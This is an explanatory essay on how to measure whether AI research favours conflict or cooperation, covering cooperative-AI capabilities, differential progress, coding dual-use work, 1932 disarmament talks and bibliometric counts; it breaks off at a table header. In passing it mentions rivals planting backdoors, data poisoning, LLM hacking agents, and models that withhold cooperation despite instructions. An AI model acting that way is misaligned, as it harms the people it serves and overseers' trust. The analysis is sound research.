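# Measuring whether AI research strengthens conflict or cooperation

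## What would it mean for AI research to favour conflict or cooperation?

Research in artificial intelligence (AI) builds abilities that people, companies, states and software agents use in dealing with one another. Some of these, called cooperation capabilities, help the parties find an agreement that leaves them all better off, check that everyone is keeping it, and make promises that others can rely on. Others, called conflict capabilities, help one party attack, coerce, deceive or exploit another. A research portfolio is the whole set of projects, papers or grants of a field, funder, company or country. Whether it favours conflict or cooperation depends on how much of its effort goes to each kind of capability and which kind is advancing faster.

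### Cooperative AI and its four groups of abilities

An estimate of this sort needs a list of what counts as cooperation. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), most of them at the laboratory DeepMind, drew up a list that later work in the field builds on. They proposed cooperative AI as a separate field of AI research that tries to help individuals, human or machine, find ways to improve their joint welfare. The field takes the parties' goals as given. Matching a machine's goals to those of its one owner is AI alignment, which they call a "vertical" problem. Cooperative AI deals with "horizontal" problems among several people or organisations whose preferences all count. A count of AI safety papers therefore doesn't measure how many papers are about cooperation.

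Dafoe and colleagues sort the abilities into understanding, communication, commitment and institutions, and they take their examples from self-driving cars and from pandemics.

| Group | On the road | Between states in a pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding: predicting others from their beliefs, goals and abilities | A car works out whether a pedestrian looking at a phone has noticed it | Governments know enough about each other's likely losses and means to agree on a fair division of costs |
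| Communication: sharing information that others can interpret and believe | A car warns the vehicles behind it of debris | A government reports an outbreak reliably, even when the news is embarrassing |
| Commitment: making promises or threats credible | A driver lets another car in, given an assurance that it will move on and not stay in the lane | Countries bind themselves in advance to go on sharing supplies in a crisis |
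| Institutions: rules and norms that shape everyone's choices | A city sets congestion charges that leave drivers better off overall | States set up a body to pool reserves and share data on disease |

Each group removes a different obstacle, as two-player games illustrate. Suppose two researchers are choosing what to work on. One prefers problem C whatever her colleague picks, and he is content with any problem as long as they share it. If he does not know her preference, he may pick problem D, and both lose. Once he understands it, he picks C. In the Stag Hunt, knowing the payoffs is not enough. Two hunters who both go after the stag get 1 each, a hunter who goes after it alone gets −1.2, and a hunter who goes after a hare gets 0. A hunter should therefore go after the stag only if the chance that the other will do the same is above 1.2/2.2, or about 55%. Communication can make hunters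 that confident in each other, because a hunter who says "stag" and expects to be believed does best by going after the stag.

Talk alone fails in the game of Chicken, where two drivers head straight for each other. Each gets 1 if both swerve and 0 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 0.5 and the other gets 1.5. Both want to announce that they will go straight, so neither has much reason to believe the other. If one driver can credibly commit to going straight, the other's best reply is to swerve, which prevents a crash. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would gain if both cooperated. A binding promise to cooperate if and only if the other player does would solve this problem. Institutions often make such promises possible by repeating the game, penalising breaches, or linking one set of dealings to another,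 as trade negotiations at the World Trade Organization do.

Negotiation and verification have no group of their own in this scheme. Negotiation falls partly under communication, because bargainers with partly opposed interests have to exchange offers and claims that the other side may doubt, and partly under institutions, which supply the rules for making and accepting offers. Verification is more scattered. Dafoe and colleagues discuss it under commitment, through reputation systems and trusted hardware, such as tamper-proof recordings from a car's sensors that can provide evidence after an accident. Related tools appear under communication, including cryptographic methods that let the owner of some data permit one narrow use of it and keep the rest private. Anyone who sorts papers by the four groups has to decide where to put a paper on sensors for arms control, for example, or count it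 twice.

### Why a list of useful skills is not enough

In Chicken, the ability to commit to going straight can prevent a crash, extract a concession or cause a crash, depending on who has it and what would have happened otherwise. If the drivers would otherwise have crashed, one driver's commitment leaves both better off. If both would otherwise have swerved, the committed driver takes half a point from the other and the total stays at 2. If both drivers can commit and do so at once, they crash.

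Jesse Clifton and Sammy Martin, both then connected with the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, generalised from such cases in *Differential Progress in Cooperative AI* (2022), a Cooperative AI Foundation seminar held on 10 March 2022. They argued that skills that help an agent succeed among other agents can lower social welfare, meaning how well the parties do overall. This is true even of skills central to cooperation. Understanding other people makes it easier to deceive them, and an agent that can commit to a peace agreement can also commit to a threat. A funder that wants to benefit everyone should therefore prioritise skills that reliably raise social welfare over those that are dangerously dual-use, meaning usable for both benefit and harm. It cannot know whether it is succeeding until someone defines and measures the difference between these two kinds of skill. Clifton and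 Martin presented early work on both the definition and the measurement, but no written paper seems to have followed.

The word "reliably" in this argument is hard to define. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity, takes it to mean raising social welfare in a wide range of environments. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) adds a wide range of partners, defining an agent's cooperative intelligence as the extent to which it achieves mutual gains across many settings and with many kinds of co-player. That can be tested, but the tests cover only settings in which an agent does well if and only if it takes up opportunities for mutual gain. An agent could score highly on them and still use the same skills to cheat where cheating benefits it, which is the possibility that worried Clifton and Martin.

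Clifton later co-wrote *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023), which tries to deal with this problem through the design of the test. It modifies the board game Diplomacy, in which seven powers fight over territory and only one can win, so good players put much of their effort into deception and betrayal. In the modified game, there is no single winner, and each year players earn points equal to the number of supply centres they hold minus the number of military units they keep. The design is meant to make skilled play depend more on abilities that promote cooperation among all the players than on other abilities, so that progress at the game would favour cooperation.

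### Differential progress

Nielsen (2024) traces Clifton and Martin's phrase, "differential technological development", to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, developed the idea for policy. They propose changing the relative timing of innovations across a technology portfolio to reduce a specific risk. That may mean delaying or halting technologies that raise the risk, and bringing forward defensive technologies, safety technologies, or substitutes such as low-emission energy. *Back-fire Risks*, a unit of the Cooperative AI Foundation's introductory course, gives the example of seat belts and fast cars, whose order of arrival affects how many people die on the roads.

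In their preprint on differential technology development, Sandbrink and his co-authors considered the name "differential progress" but chose "differential technology development", a narrower term, to fit the existing literature on responsible innovation. The wider term fits AI better, since much of what matters, such as a bargaining protocol or a way of training agents, is hardly a technology in the everyday sense. Differential progress here means that risk-reducing abilities advance faster than risk-increasing ones. A year of great progress in negotiation research can still be a bad year by this standard if research on deception advanced faster.

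To apply the idea, people must be able to foresee or identify what a technology will do and to affect its timing. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are sometimes possible. The Cooperative AI Foundation says it is not yet clear what differential development would look like for cooperative AI. In practice, researchers in the field tend to weigh the risks case by case when they choose a direction or decide whether to publish.

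### What a system can do and what it tends to do

Research can advance what an AI system can do or change what it tends to do. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, written for grant applicants, calls these capabilities and propensities. The foundation prefers metrics that separate desirable from undesirable capabilities, or desirable from undesirable uses of the same capability. Propensities are no easier to label. The foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* gives the example of punitiveness, which can hold an agreement together or start a feud.

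Recent experiments show that a model may be able to cooperate and still not do so. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested language-model agents in a situation where they could help others at no loss to themselves. Some models disregarded the collective outcome even when explicitly told to cooperate, and more capable models sometimes cooperated less. Models that understood the task but withheld help responded to tiny incentives, while models that struggled to carry out the task benefited from explicit protocols. A poor result on a test of cooperation therefore has at least two possible causes, withholding help and lacking the skill to help, and research that improves negotiating skill would address only the second. Similarly, a model that has learned to deceive well will not necessarily do so.

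### Where to look, and which quantity to look for

An observer can examine a research portfolio through its inputs, its outputs or the abilities that result. Inputs are money and staff. The Cooperative AI Foundation, for example, lists grants of $500,000 to a Carnegie Mellon University laboratory that works on the game theory of cooperation between machines, and $347,424 to a University of Michigan project on measuring cooperation among competing AI algorithms. Outputs are papers and patents. Budgets are available earlier and share a common unit, but they show what researchers intended to study. Papers and patents describe what researchers did in enough detail to classify it, but omit work that companies and armed forces keep secret.

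Benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a system can do, come closest to measuring what matters here. The Index of Differential Capabilities, for example, divides the average payoff of a model's aggressive strategies by that of its cooperative ones, and *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still applied it to new models. But it is hard to attribute a change in benchmark results to particular research. A language model may become a better negotiator because its developer trained a larger model on more text, even if nobody did research on negotiation. The forum post *Cooperative AI* defends the field of that name on related grounds, arguing that the potentially dangerous skills are developing outside the field anyway and that the field should study them and try to steer them. If that is right, papers and grants labelled "cooperation" could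 be a poor guide to how fast the abilities themselves are developing.

Whichever of these an observer picks, it is easy to confuse the total stock of work, its current growth, and its effect on the world. Suppose a field has 1,000 papers on conflict capabilities, growing by 10% a year, and 100 on cooperation, growing by 50%. Cooperation has the higher growth rate, but over the next year the field adds 100 papers on conflict and only 50 on cooperation. At constant rates, the two stocks would take more than seven years to become equal. An observer could therefore say truthfully that cooperation research is booming, even though most new work is on conflict.

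The effect of research is a separate question, because it depends on who takes up an ability and what they do with it. Dafoe and colleagues hypothesise that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill tend to be good on balance. They argue this partly on the grounds that gains in coercive skill largely cancel out when both sides make them, whereas gains in cooperative skill add up. If so, even a research portfolio split equally between coercive and cooperative skills could leave the world better off. But coercive gains cancel out only if both sides acquire the ability at roughly the same time. The argument is also more convincing for skills that only redistribute wealth than for destructive ones, where it has to rely on deterrence. Cooperation can also harm people outside the group, as when firms fix prices at their customers' expense.

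### Who would use such a number

Sandbrink and colleagues name the likely users: governments setting research priorities or regulating technology, philanthropic funders, and companies. The Cooperative AI Foundation, for instance, judges possible work by its importance, tractability and neglectedness. Neglectedness depends on whether the work would happen anyway, and so partly on what everyone else is funding. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced a fund of up to $10 million in June 2026, together with the foundation, Schmidt Sciences and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Whoever allocates that money may have to choose, for example, between a project on credible commitments among AI agents and one on detecting deception, and knowing which area is more neglected would help them decide.

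Other users need different quantities. A government considering restrictions on a tool cares most about what the tool can already do. A laboratory deciding whether to publish a result cares about the effect of that result, so a ratio for the whole field is of little use to it.

The closest thing to a direct measurement of the balance between conflict and cooperation seems to be a 2020 citation count by Dafoe and colleagues. They used keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma" to guess whether a paper on interacting agents dealt with common interests, mixed motives or pure conflict, then looked at which of these papers other fields cited. In machine learning and reinforcement learning, around 10–15% of the citations to multi-agent work went to papers on pure conflict. The figure was 2% for economics papers and 4% for other multi-agent papers. They took this to suggest that machine learning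 had neglected situations in which cooperation is possible. They acknowledge that the keywords are a rough proxy, and the count predates the present generation of language models. It also measures attention to kinds of game rather than abilities. Researchers study two-player games of pure conflict partly because the mathematics is tractable, and a technique from work on poker later made algorithms perform better in games with mixed motives.

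## How can dual-use work be sorted?

When Dafoe and colleagues counted citations, they sorted papers by the kind of game each one dealt with. A coder, the person or program that assigns papers and grants to categories, could use at least three other rules: the work's stated purpose, who pays for or uses it, and its likely effect. All four will usually put a paper about fairer voting rules in the same category. They often give different results for dual-use work, so the choice of rule can decide which kind of research appears to be ahead.

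### One method under four rules

Suppose a laboratory publishes a protocol that lets a software agent make binding commitments. The agent hands over money, or control of some equipment, to a program that nobody can alter afterwards and that carries out a rule of the form "if you do X, I will do Y". States could use the protocol for a peace agreement or a threat by changing only X and Y. Two states could each pledge to withdraw their troops if sensors confirm that the other has withdrawn, or one state could pledge to shell a port unless its neighbour gives up a province.

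By topic, this looks like cooperation research, since commitment is one of the four groups of abilities in cooperative AI. But a coder whose list of conflict topics included "deterrence" or "coercion" could equally justify classifying it as conflict research. Finer topics help a little. Dafoe and colleagues ask whether multilateral commitment devices, which take effect only when several parties consent, lean more towards cooperation than unilateral ones. Legal contracts are the usual example, and the idea is plausible because people rarely consent to being threatened. But sorting by this distinction still misclassifies some cases. Under the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, each participating US state pledges to give its electoral votes to the winner of the national vote once enough other states have pledged the same. These pledges are unilateral, but together they function as a shared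 agreement. A price-fixing cartel has the consent of all its members but harms their customers.

A coder who sorts papers by stated purpose reads the abstract and the introduction. A protocol counts as cooperation if its authors write that they want AI agents to keep their promises, but the same protocol counts as conflict if a defence contractor presents it as a deterrent.

Dual-use work is easy to sort by funder, because funders keep records. The protocol would count as cooperation if a peace charity funded it and as conflict if a defence ministry did. But a defence ministry may want a ceasefire that it can check, and the wording of military grants is a poor guide to what the money buys. Knowing who actually uses the work is more informative than knowing who funded it, but users appear later, and anyone can become one once the code is public.

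Expected effect comes closest to what a funder wants to know, but it is the hardest to establish. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, argue that whether an AI technology favours attack or defence depends on what the system can do, who has access to it, how easily people can adapt it, how it spreads, what safeguards surround it, and the social and political setting. The same system can favour attackers in one field and defenders in another. A coder who considers all these factors still needs numbers that nobody has. Suppose that each use of the protocol for a peace agreement makes the parties better off by 4 units in total, and each use for a threat makes them worse off by 6. The protocol then does good on average only if more than 60% of its uses are for agreements. Two sensible coders could estimate that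 share at 50% and 70% and so choose opposite labels.

| Rule | What the coder looks at | Label for the commitment protocol | What would change the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Subject terms and methods | Cooperation, if commitment is on the list of cooperation topics | A list of conflict topics that includes deterrence |
| Stated purpose | Abstract, introduction, ethics statement | Cooperation, if the authors write about keeping promises | Authors who present it as a deterrent |
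| Payer or user | Grant records, named partners | Conflict, if a defence ministry pays | A grant from a peace charity, or adoption by mediators |
| Expected effect | Likely users, access, safeguards | Unclear | Evidence on how many of its uses are threats |

### What authors say about attack tools

Research on hacking provides some evidence about how far a coder can rely on stated purposes. Penetration testers attack a computer system with its owner's permission to find its weak points. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) examines papers that introduce language-model agents able to carry out such attacks largely by themselves. Anyone who obtains one of these agents can use it to attack a system without the owner's permission.

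The study covers 54 papers from 2023 to 2026. Happe and Cito found 35 of them by searching Scopus, a database of scholarly publications, and another 19 among papers that cite two early works in the field, one of which was their own. They left out benchmarks and programs that only generate exploits. They scored each paper on eleven points, drawn mainly from the Menlo Report, a 2012 statement of ethical principles for computing research, and from the 2026 ethics rules of six security conferences. They marked most points as addressed explicitly, partly or not at all, and some could also be marked "not applicable". Happe coded the papers and discussed the hard cases with Cito. Two language models coded the papers again from the same instructions, and the two researchers settled every disagreement.

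Every paper named someone who would benefit. In 39 of them, the benefit was relief for a shortage of testers or wider access to security testing, and in 8 it was preparing defenders. Thirty-one papers (57%) acknowledged that the work was dual-use, 12 of them without a concrete example. Only 8 papers (15%) reported a concrete countermeasure, such as telling a vendor about a new vulnerability, restricting access to the code for security reasons, or giving defenders advice specific to language-model attackers. Including generic advice, such as hardening one's systems, raises the share to a third. By comparison, 91% described how the agent was kept from doing damage during the experiments.

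Recognising dual use was only weakly linked to taking concrete steps against it. Of the 31 papers that recognised dual use, 7 reported a concrete countermeasure, compared with 1 of the other 23. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12). Recognition was much more strongly linked to giving generic advice, which appeared in 52% of the papers that recognised dual use and 9% of the others.

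Sorting these papers by stated purpose would therefore put nearly all of them under security or education, although each describes a working attack tool and 21 have released code. Attack research can help defenders, so the benign label may sometimes be right, but the stated purpose doesn't show when. A coder also can't treat an admission of dual use as a sign of restraint, because such admissions appeared in 70% of the papers with released code or prompts and 44% of those without.

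Happe and Cito measured what authors report, and some authors may have taken precautions that they didn't write down. On the most generous assumptions, which count all unreleased code as withheld to prevent abuse, the share with countermeasures rises to 70%. All six conferences now reserve the right to reject papers that break their ethics rules, but Happe and Cito expect that authors can satisfy most of these rules by documenting possible harms without preventing them. Statements of purpose may therefore become longer and more cautious after 2026 while the tools stay the same, which would make changes in stated purposes over time harder to interpret.

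### Does more cooperative skill do good overall?

Sorting dual-use work by expected effect would be easier if there were a general rule for whether skills like making commitments do more good than harm. The closest thing to such a rule is Dafoe and colleagues' hypothesis that large, widely shared gains in cooperative skill do good on balance.

They argue that cooperation by definition makes the cooperators better off, while harm to outsiders is a secondary effect. If the skill is widespread, the direct benefits should often be larger than that harm. They also think that gains in coercive skill cancel out, whereas gains in cooperative skill reinforce each other, because each party benefits from helping its partner cooperate better. Their last argument is historical: from single cells to multicellular organisms and from tribes to states, larger cooperative structures seem to have done better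 than smaller parasitic or quarrelling ones.

A simple example shows how far the cancelling argument holds. Suppose two parties divide 10 units in proportion to their coercive skill. If they are equally skilled, they get 5 each, and this doesn't change if both double their skill. If only one doubles it, that party gets about 6.7 and the other 3.3. If a shared gain in cooperative skill raises the total to 12, they get 6 each. These results favour the hypothesis. But if doubling coercive skill uses up 1 unit of each party's share, both end up with 4, which is less than they had before. Gains that cancel can therefore still waste money and talent, which matters when assessing a research portfolio.

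Dafoe and colleagues argue that deterrence makes destructive skills cancel out too. They point out that nuclear weapons have not led to more destruction, because leaders who have them have greatly reduced their aggression toward one another. This evidence is weak because a dangerous arrangement can last a long time by luck. If the chance of nuclear war were 1% every year, there would still be a 45% chance of getting through eighty years without one.

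Collusion is a harder test of the hypothesis. Competition between sellers is useful here because it prevents them from cooperating. Dafoe and colleagues cite work in economics and law on the risk that pricing algorithms will collude even without explicit communication. A handful of sellers can coordinate far more easily than a million buyers, so sellers would have much more opportunity to use cooperative skill even if, as defenders of the hypothesis could answer, customers gained it too.

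Cooperation that excludes outsiders poses a similar problem. Reputation systems on the dark web help criminals trust one another, and greater cohesion within one country can endanger its rivals. The members gain, but whether the world gains depends on how many people are outside the group and how badly it treats them. The claim that larger cooperative structures win in the end is little help to a coder, who has to judge a paper's effects over years, not evolutionary time.

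The hypothesis applies only to gains that are broadly distributed, so it doesn't cover cases where a few companies or governments obtain the best negotiating agents. A coder can't use it to call a paper cooperative without knowing who will get the skill, which is seldom clear from the paper.

Another objection is that skills of cooperation are also skills of manipulation. An agent whose interests partly conflict with another's has to send messages that the other will take as honest, and so does a liar. The usual reply, that developers are building these skills anyway, has some merit, but a coder who discounts a paper's harm for this reason has to discount its benefit too. If a bargaining skill would have appeared within months without the paper, the paper did little harm and also contributed little to cooperation.

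Research that makes honest use easier than dishonest use survives the objection. Dafoe and colleagues suggest trusted mediators, reputation systems and hardware that verifies observations, which all help truthful parties to be believed. They also suggest that skill at cheap talk (costless, non-binding messages) may favour cooperation, because a listener can ignore a channel that does more harm than good. This protects only listeners who notice the harm. Sorting by keywords can also misclassify cooperative research, because punishment often sustains cooperation. Parties to a contract, for example, agree to penalties for breaking it, so a coder who treats every paper on punishment as conflict research will exclude some of the work that helps agreements hold.

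### The 1932 attempt to label weapons

In 1932, governments tried to sort weapons into offensive and defensive ones at a disarmament conference in Geneva held by the League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations. The conference endorsed the idea of banning certain types of weapon or placing them under international control. According to the League's *Report to the General Commission* (1932), the delegates agreed on 22 April that expert committees should select the weapons that were most specifically offensive, most effective against national defence, or most threatening to civilians.

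The League of Nations' *Conference Documents, Volume I* (1932) records a disagreement over which tanks were offensive. One group of delegations considered all tanks offensive, a second drew the line at about 20 to 25 tons, and France drew it at 70 tons, arguing that nothing lighter could break into a modern fortress. France added that defenders need tanks for counter-attacks, and that a very heavy tank can serve as a mobile fortress because it is hard to move far from prepared ground. Weight was easy to measure, but it could be used to argue that a tank was offensive or that it was defensive. Some delegations also feared that countries with strong metal industries would design farm tractors for later conversion into tanks. Others replied that a converted tractor would always be worse than a real tank.

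Lack of technical knowledge was not the main problem. The experts could say, for example, that breaking through about two metres of concrete took a gun with a calibre above 320 millimetres. In a telegram to Washington on 31 May, Gibson, the acting chairman of the American delegation, blamed politics for the failure even to agree on a definition of a tank. He said the powers defeated in the First World War wanted to abolish every weapon that the peace treaties denied them, France wanted no limits on mechanised warfare, and Britain feared limits on lighter vehicles. Gibson was not neutral, since his delegation was pressing to abolish tanks.

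The Auckland Star's *Land Armaments* (1932) reported that in early June the land committee admitted it could not agree unanimously on the offensiveness of any single land weapon. The Wanganui Chronicle's *Air Armaments* (1932) reported that the air committee had rejected, by 22 votes to 7, a German proposal to class all military aviation as offensive, and had then resolved that all air armaments could be used offensively to some extent. Because that resolution covered every aircraft, it was no help in choosing which ones to ban.

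The committee on chemical weapons did better. In effect, it gave up trying to label substances and labelled their uses instead. Its members disagreed about whether gas was offensive, but they all agreed that it threatened civilians, because nobody can control where gas goes after releasing it. They concluded in the League of Nations report that chemicals are weapons "only in virtue of the use that is made of them". They accepted that police might use tear gas, although they wanted to keep it out of war.

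A company or funder assessing its own AI research portfolio has a reason to prefer one definition over another, much as countries negotiating a treaty do. The chemical committee's success suggests asking about particular harms whose mechanism a coder can identify. That doesn't always produce agreement. In 1932, some delegations argued that armoured cars threatened civilians because they could drive deep into a country, and others disagreed.

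### How easily can an observer tell the uses apart?

Research on arms control has since turned to the different and often easier question of how readily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. This property, called distinguishability, makes dual use a matter of degree and depends on the technology's physical features, how people develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it from one use to the other.

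The great naval powers limited their battleships in 1922 without any inspections, because heavy guns and armour made a battleship easy to tell from a merchant ship. A 1964 proposal to freeze American and Soviet ballistic missiles failed largely because Soviet space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites as the missiles. By the early 1970s, the missiles stood in underground silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. The two governments could then agree on limits and check them with their own intelligence. With satellites, military and civilian uses became harder to tell apart. As spacecraft became able to dock in orbit, a craft that could repair a satellite could also sabotage one, and talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed repeatedly between 1978 and 1989.

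A second property, integration, is how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the economy. Civilian and military nuclear plants are hard to tell apart, but they are few and isolated, so inspectors who visit them learn little about the rest of a country's forces, and states have accepted such inspections. When a technology's civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart and it is used everywhere, as with cyber weapons, inspectors would need to see a great deal and would learn many unrelated secrets.

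The commitment protocol does badly on both counts. It has no physical features, such as armour or a launch site, to mark it as military, and changing one rule can turn a promise into a threat. If it spread through commerce, banks and armies would run the same code. An agent that breaks into computer networks is easier to recognise by its function, but its function doesn't reveal who is using it, because a hired security tester and a criminal can run the same program. Coders can't use the distinction between civilian and military to separate cooperation from conflict, because a military hotline can prevent a war and a civilian can commit fraud. They also need to date their labels, because a technology's civilian and military uses can become easier or harder to tell apart within a decade, as happened with rockets and satellites.

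### Four risks instead of two labels

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines which kinds of AI safety research countries such as the United States and China could safely do together. It judges each area by four separate risks instead of choosing between two labels. Joint work might advance AI capabilities everywhere, including harmful capabilities, help a rival more than oneself, expose sensitive information, or give a rival an opening to do harm, for instance by planting a backdoor (a hidden way into a system).

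One of the areas is verification, which they define as technical procedures for certifying claims about an AI system or its resources, such as where data centres are located or how much computing power is behind a model. Verification is a good test for any sorting scheme because agreements depend on it, but it could also help spies.

| Risk | Why it may be low for verification research | Where it may be higher |
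|---|---|---|
| Advancing AI capabilities everywhere | Confirming how much computing power went into a model does not improve the model | Mathematical checks of a system may reveal properties its developers did not know about |
| Helping a rival more than oneself | The parties can restrict checks to facts that both already know | A rival may make better use of newly discovered properties |
| Exposing sensitive information | Some proposed devices work independently of the design of the AI chips | Joint work on hardware may require knowledge of secret designs, and inspectors may see a data centre's security systems |
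| Giving a rival an opening to do harm | Open development, with rewards for finding flaws, makes tampering easier to discover | A rival could build in a backdoor and pretend to comply |

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that rivals can cooperate more easily on verification and shared protocols (agreed procedures and best practices) than on shared infrastructure or methods of evaluating models. Evaluation carries a risk that most verification work avoids, because the techniques evaluators develop to draw out a model's best performance can also be applied directly to make a system more capable. Asking a model to "think step by step", for example, turned out to be useful for both purposes.

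A funder could also use the four-part judgement to decide how to address each problem. Openness reduces the danger of backdoors but does not hide the layout of a data centre. A single "dual-use" label would not distinguish these two problems.

The scheme has two gaps as a measure of the balance between conflict and cooperation. First, it leaves out benefits, which Bucknall and colleagues deliberately set aside, so a survey of terminology could score low on all four risks and still help nobody reach an agreement. There is a strong case that verification research has benefits, since American and Soviet scientists helped arms control during the Cold War by working together on checking nuclear tests, but a coder has to record those benefits separately. Second, helping a rival is a risk only from one side's point of view, so a coder has to note whose risk it is. The country that is behind gains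 from the same result, and for the world it may make an agreement more likely or merely speed up the race.

### A codebook with room for doubt

A workable codebook (the written instructions that coders follow) would keep the four sorting rules in separate fields, so nobody has to choose between them in advance. The entries below are for the commitment protocol, assuming that a civilian funder paid for it and its code was published.

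| Field | Possible answers | Entry for the commitment protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Topic (any number) | Understanding, communication, commitment, institutions, attack, coercion, deception, other | Commitment, and coercion if the authors analyse threats |
| Stated purpose (any number) | Help parties agree, defend, deter or attack, advance knowledge, not stated | Help parties agree |
| Payer | Civilian, military, both, not stated | Civilian |
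| Named users | Civilian, military, both, not stated | Not stated |
| Consent | All parties must agree before it works, or one party can use it alone | One party can use it alone |
| Access | Public, restricted, withheld, not stated | Public |
| Countermeasures against misuse | Concrete, generic, none reported, not applicable | None reported |
| Each of the four risks, and for whom | Low, high, unclear | Low for advancing AI capabilities, unclear for the rest |
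| Expected effect | Cooperation, conflict, both, neither, indeterminate | Indeterminate |

Coders would record the topic from the methods and results before reading the authors' account of the benefits, which is nearly always favourable. They would record the expected effect last and give a reason for their choice. A second coder would follow the same instructions independently, because some labels will be wrong however careful the instructions are.

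"Indeterminate" needs a strict definition, or coders will use it for every difficult paper. They would use it only when the effect depends on a fact they cannot establish, and they would have to name that fact. For the protocol, that fact is the share of uses that are threats. "Both" would apply when there is evidence of each effect, as with a tool that mediators and extortionists already use. "Not stated" would cover missing information that a coder may be able to find elsewhere, such as the name of a funder.

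An analyst can then report a range for the ratio of cooperation to conflict. Suppose coders label 30 of 100 papers as cooperation, 40 as conflict, 10 as both and 20 as indeterminate. Counting the 10 papers with both labels on each side gives 40 for cooperation and 50 for conflict, a ratio of 0.8. If all the indeterminate papers favoured conflict, the ratio would be 40 to 70, or about 0.57. If they all favoured cooperation, it would be 60 to 50, or 1.2.

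## What do counts of published papers show?

Two people can code a few dozen papers with a codebook, as Happe and Cito did, but AI researchers publish hundreds of thousands of articles a year. To count research on that scale, people search for keywords, group papers by their citations, have a language model label them, or trace them to patents. These are methods of bibliometrics, which measures research by counting and classifying publications, citations and patents. Most people who have made such counts were studying something else, such as military research, AI safety or surveillance, so their counts cover only part of the conflict side or the cooperation side, and often part of both.

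### Keyword searches and military research

To count papers by keyword, a researcher chooses a database, a period and a query, then removes duplicates and irrelevant results. Galán, Carrasco and LaTorre (2022) did this in *Military Applications of Machine Learning*. In January 2022 they searched the core collection of Web of Science, a large index of journals and conference proceedings, for documents up to the end of 2021 whose title, abstract or keywords contained both "machine learning" and "military*" (the asterisk allows any ending). After they removed documents that were not about machine learning in a military setting, 525 remained.

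That is a small number for a subject on which governments spend heavily, and the query is part of the reason. It misses papers that use only "deep learning" or "neural network", and papers that use "combat" or "missile" but never "military". Galán and colleagues also had no access to military databases. The invented titles below show which papers the query would find, assuming each paper's abstract and keywords use the same words as its title.

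| Invented title | Would the query find it? | Conflict or cooperation? |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning predicts post-traumatic stress in military veterans | Yes | Neither |
| Machine learning for monitoring a military ceasefire | Yes | Cooperation |
| Deep reinforcement learning for air combat | No | Conflict |
| Neural networks for missile guidance | No | Conflict |

Papers like the one in the first row are a noticeable share of the 525. Galán and colleagues sorted the themes they found for 2016 onwards into five groups. Two of these are military medicine and psychological and behavioural disorders, the latter mainly among people who served in Iraq and Afghanistan. A third, which they call soldier analytics, includes work on assessing suicide risk. Web of Science classified 19 of the documents under psychiatry and 11 under surgery, compared with 161 under electrical and electronic engineering.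 The count of 525 therefore leaves out some conflict research and includes some papers that are not conflict research, and only reading the documents would show which error is larger.

The trend is a little more informative than the total. Publications were few before 2016 and then rose quickly, apart from a slight dip during the pandemic. If the query missed the same fraction of military papers every year, this growth rate would be right even though the total was wrong. But each time authors move to a newer term, such as "large language model", a query for "machine learning" misses more of their papers.

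A keyword search for cooperation research would have a different problem, because its main words have other meanings in computing. "Verification" usually refers to checking that a program meets its specification, or that a face or voice belongs to the right person. A "commitment" can be a cryptographic technique. "Cooperation" often describes robots that carry a box together and have no conflicting interests. A search for these words would return thousands of papers unrelated to agreements, and a narrower search would miss many relevant ones.

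### Citation clusters

Citations can connect papers that have no vocabulary in common. An analyst first measures how closely each pair of papers is related, using whether one cites the other, how many references they share (bibliographic coupling), or how often later papers cite them together (co-citation). A program then groups strongly connected papers into clusters, and someone reads a few papers from each cluster to name it.

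Galán and colleagues used a version of this method with keywords in place of papers. If one keyword appears in *a* documents, another in *b*, and both in *c*, the strength of the link between them is *c*² / (*a* × *b*). This is 0 if the two never appear together and 1 if they always do. If "drone" appears in 50 documents, "object detection" in 20, and both in 10, the link is 100/1,000, or 0.1. Galán and colleagues used these links to separate the 525 documents into themes such as trauma, soldiers and object detection, without choosing the themes beforehand.

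The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project linked to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), has used citation clusters to study AI safety. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* includes data poisoning, algorithmic fairness, explainable machine learning and gender bias among the notable clusters. Clusters are a poor tool for separating conflict from cooperation, as data poisoning shows. Data poisoning means corrupting the data a system learns from so that it misbehaves. People who invent such attacks and people who defend against them read and cite each other, so their papers tend to end up in the same cluster. Papers on threats and papers on promises could also share a cluster, since both draw on the game theory of commitment.

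Co-citation clusters also form slowly, because a new paper can't join one until other papers have cited it, although bibliographic coupling can place it at once. A small subject that draws on several disciplines may never get its own cluster. For instance, research on verifying AI agreements uses ideas from arms control, chip design and cryptography, and a clustering program could easily scatter its papers among all three.

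### A language model reads three conferences

An analyst can define each category and have a language model label every paper from its title and abstract, usually with a reason. Unlike a keyword search, this can find papers that use an unfamiliar name for a subject. But the model can't take account of anything left out of the title and abstract, and it makes mistakes, which matter most when the category is rare.

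The broadest recent count of this kind dates from August 2026. It covers every main-conference paper accepted from 2019 onward at three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, except for NeurIPS 2026, which had not yet taken place. The model DeepSeek V4 Flash sorted 55,794 papers into four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. It put 2,328 of them, or 4.2%, under AI safety.

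| Conference year | Safety share | Safety papers out of all accepted |
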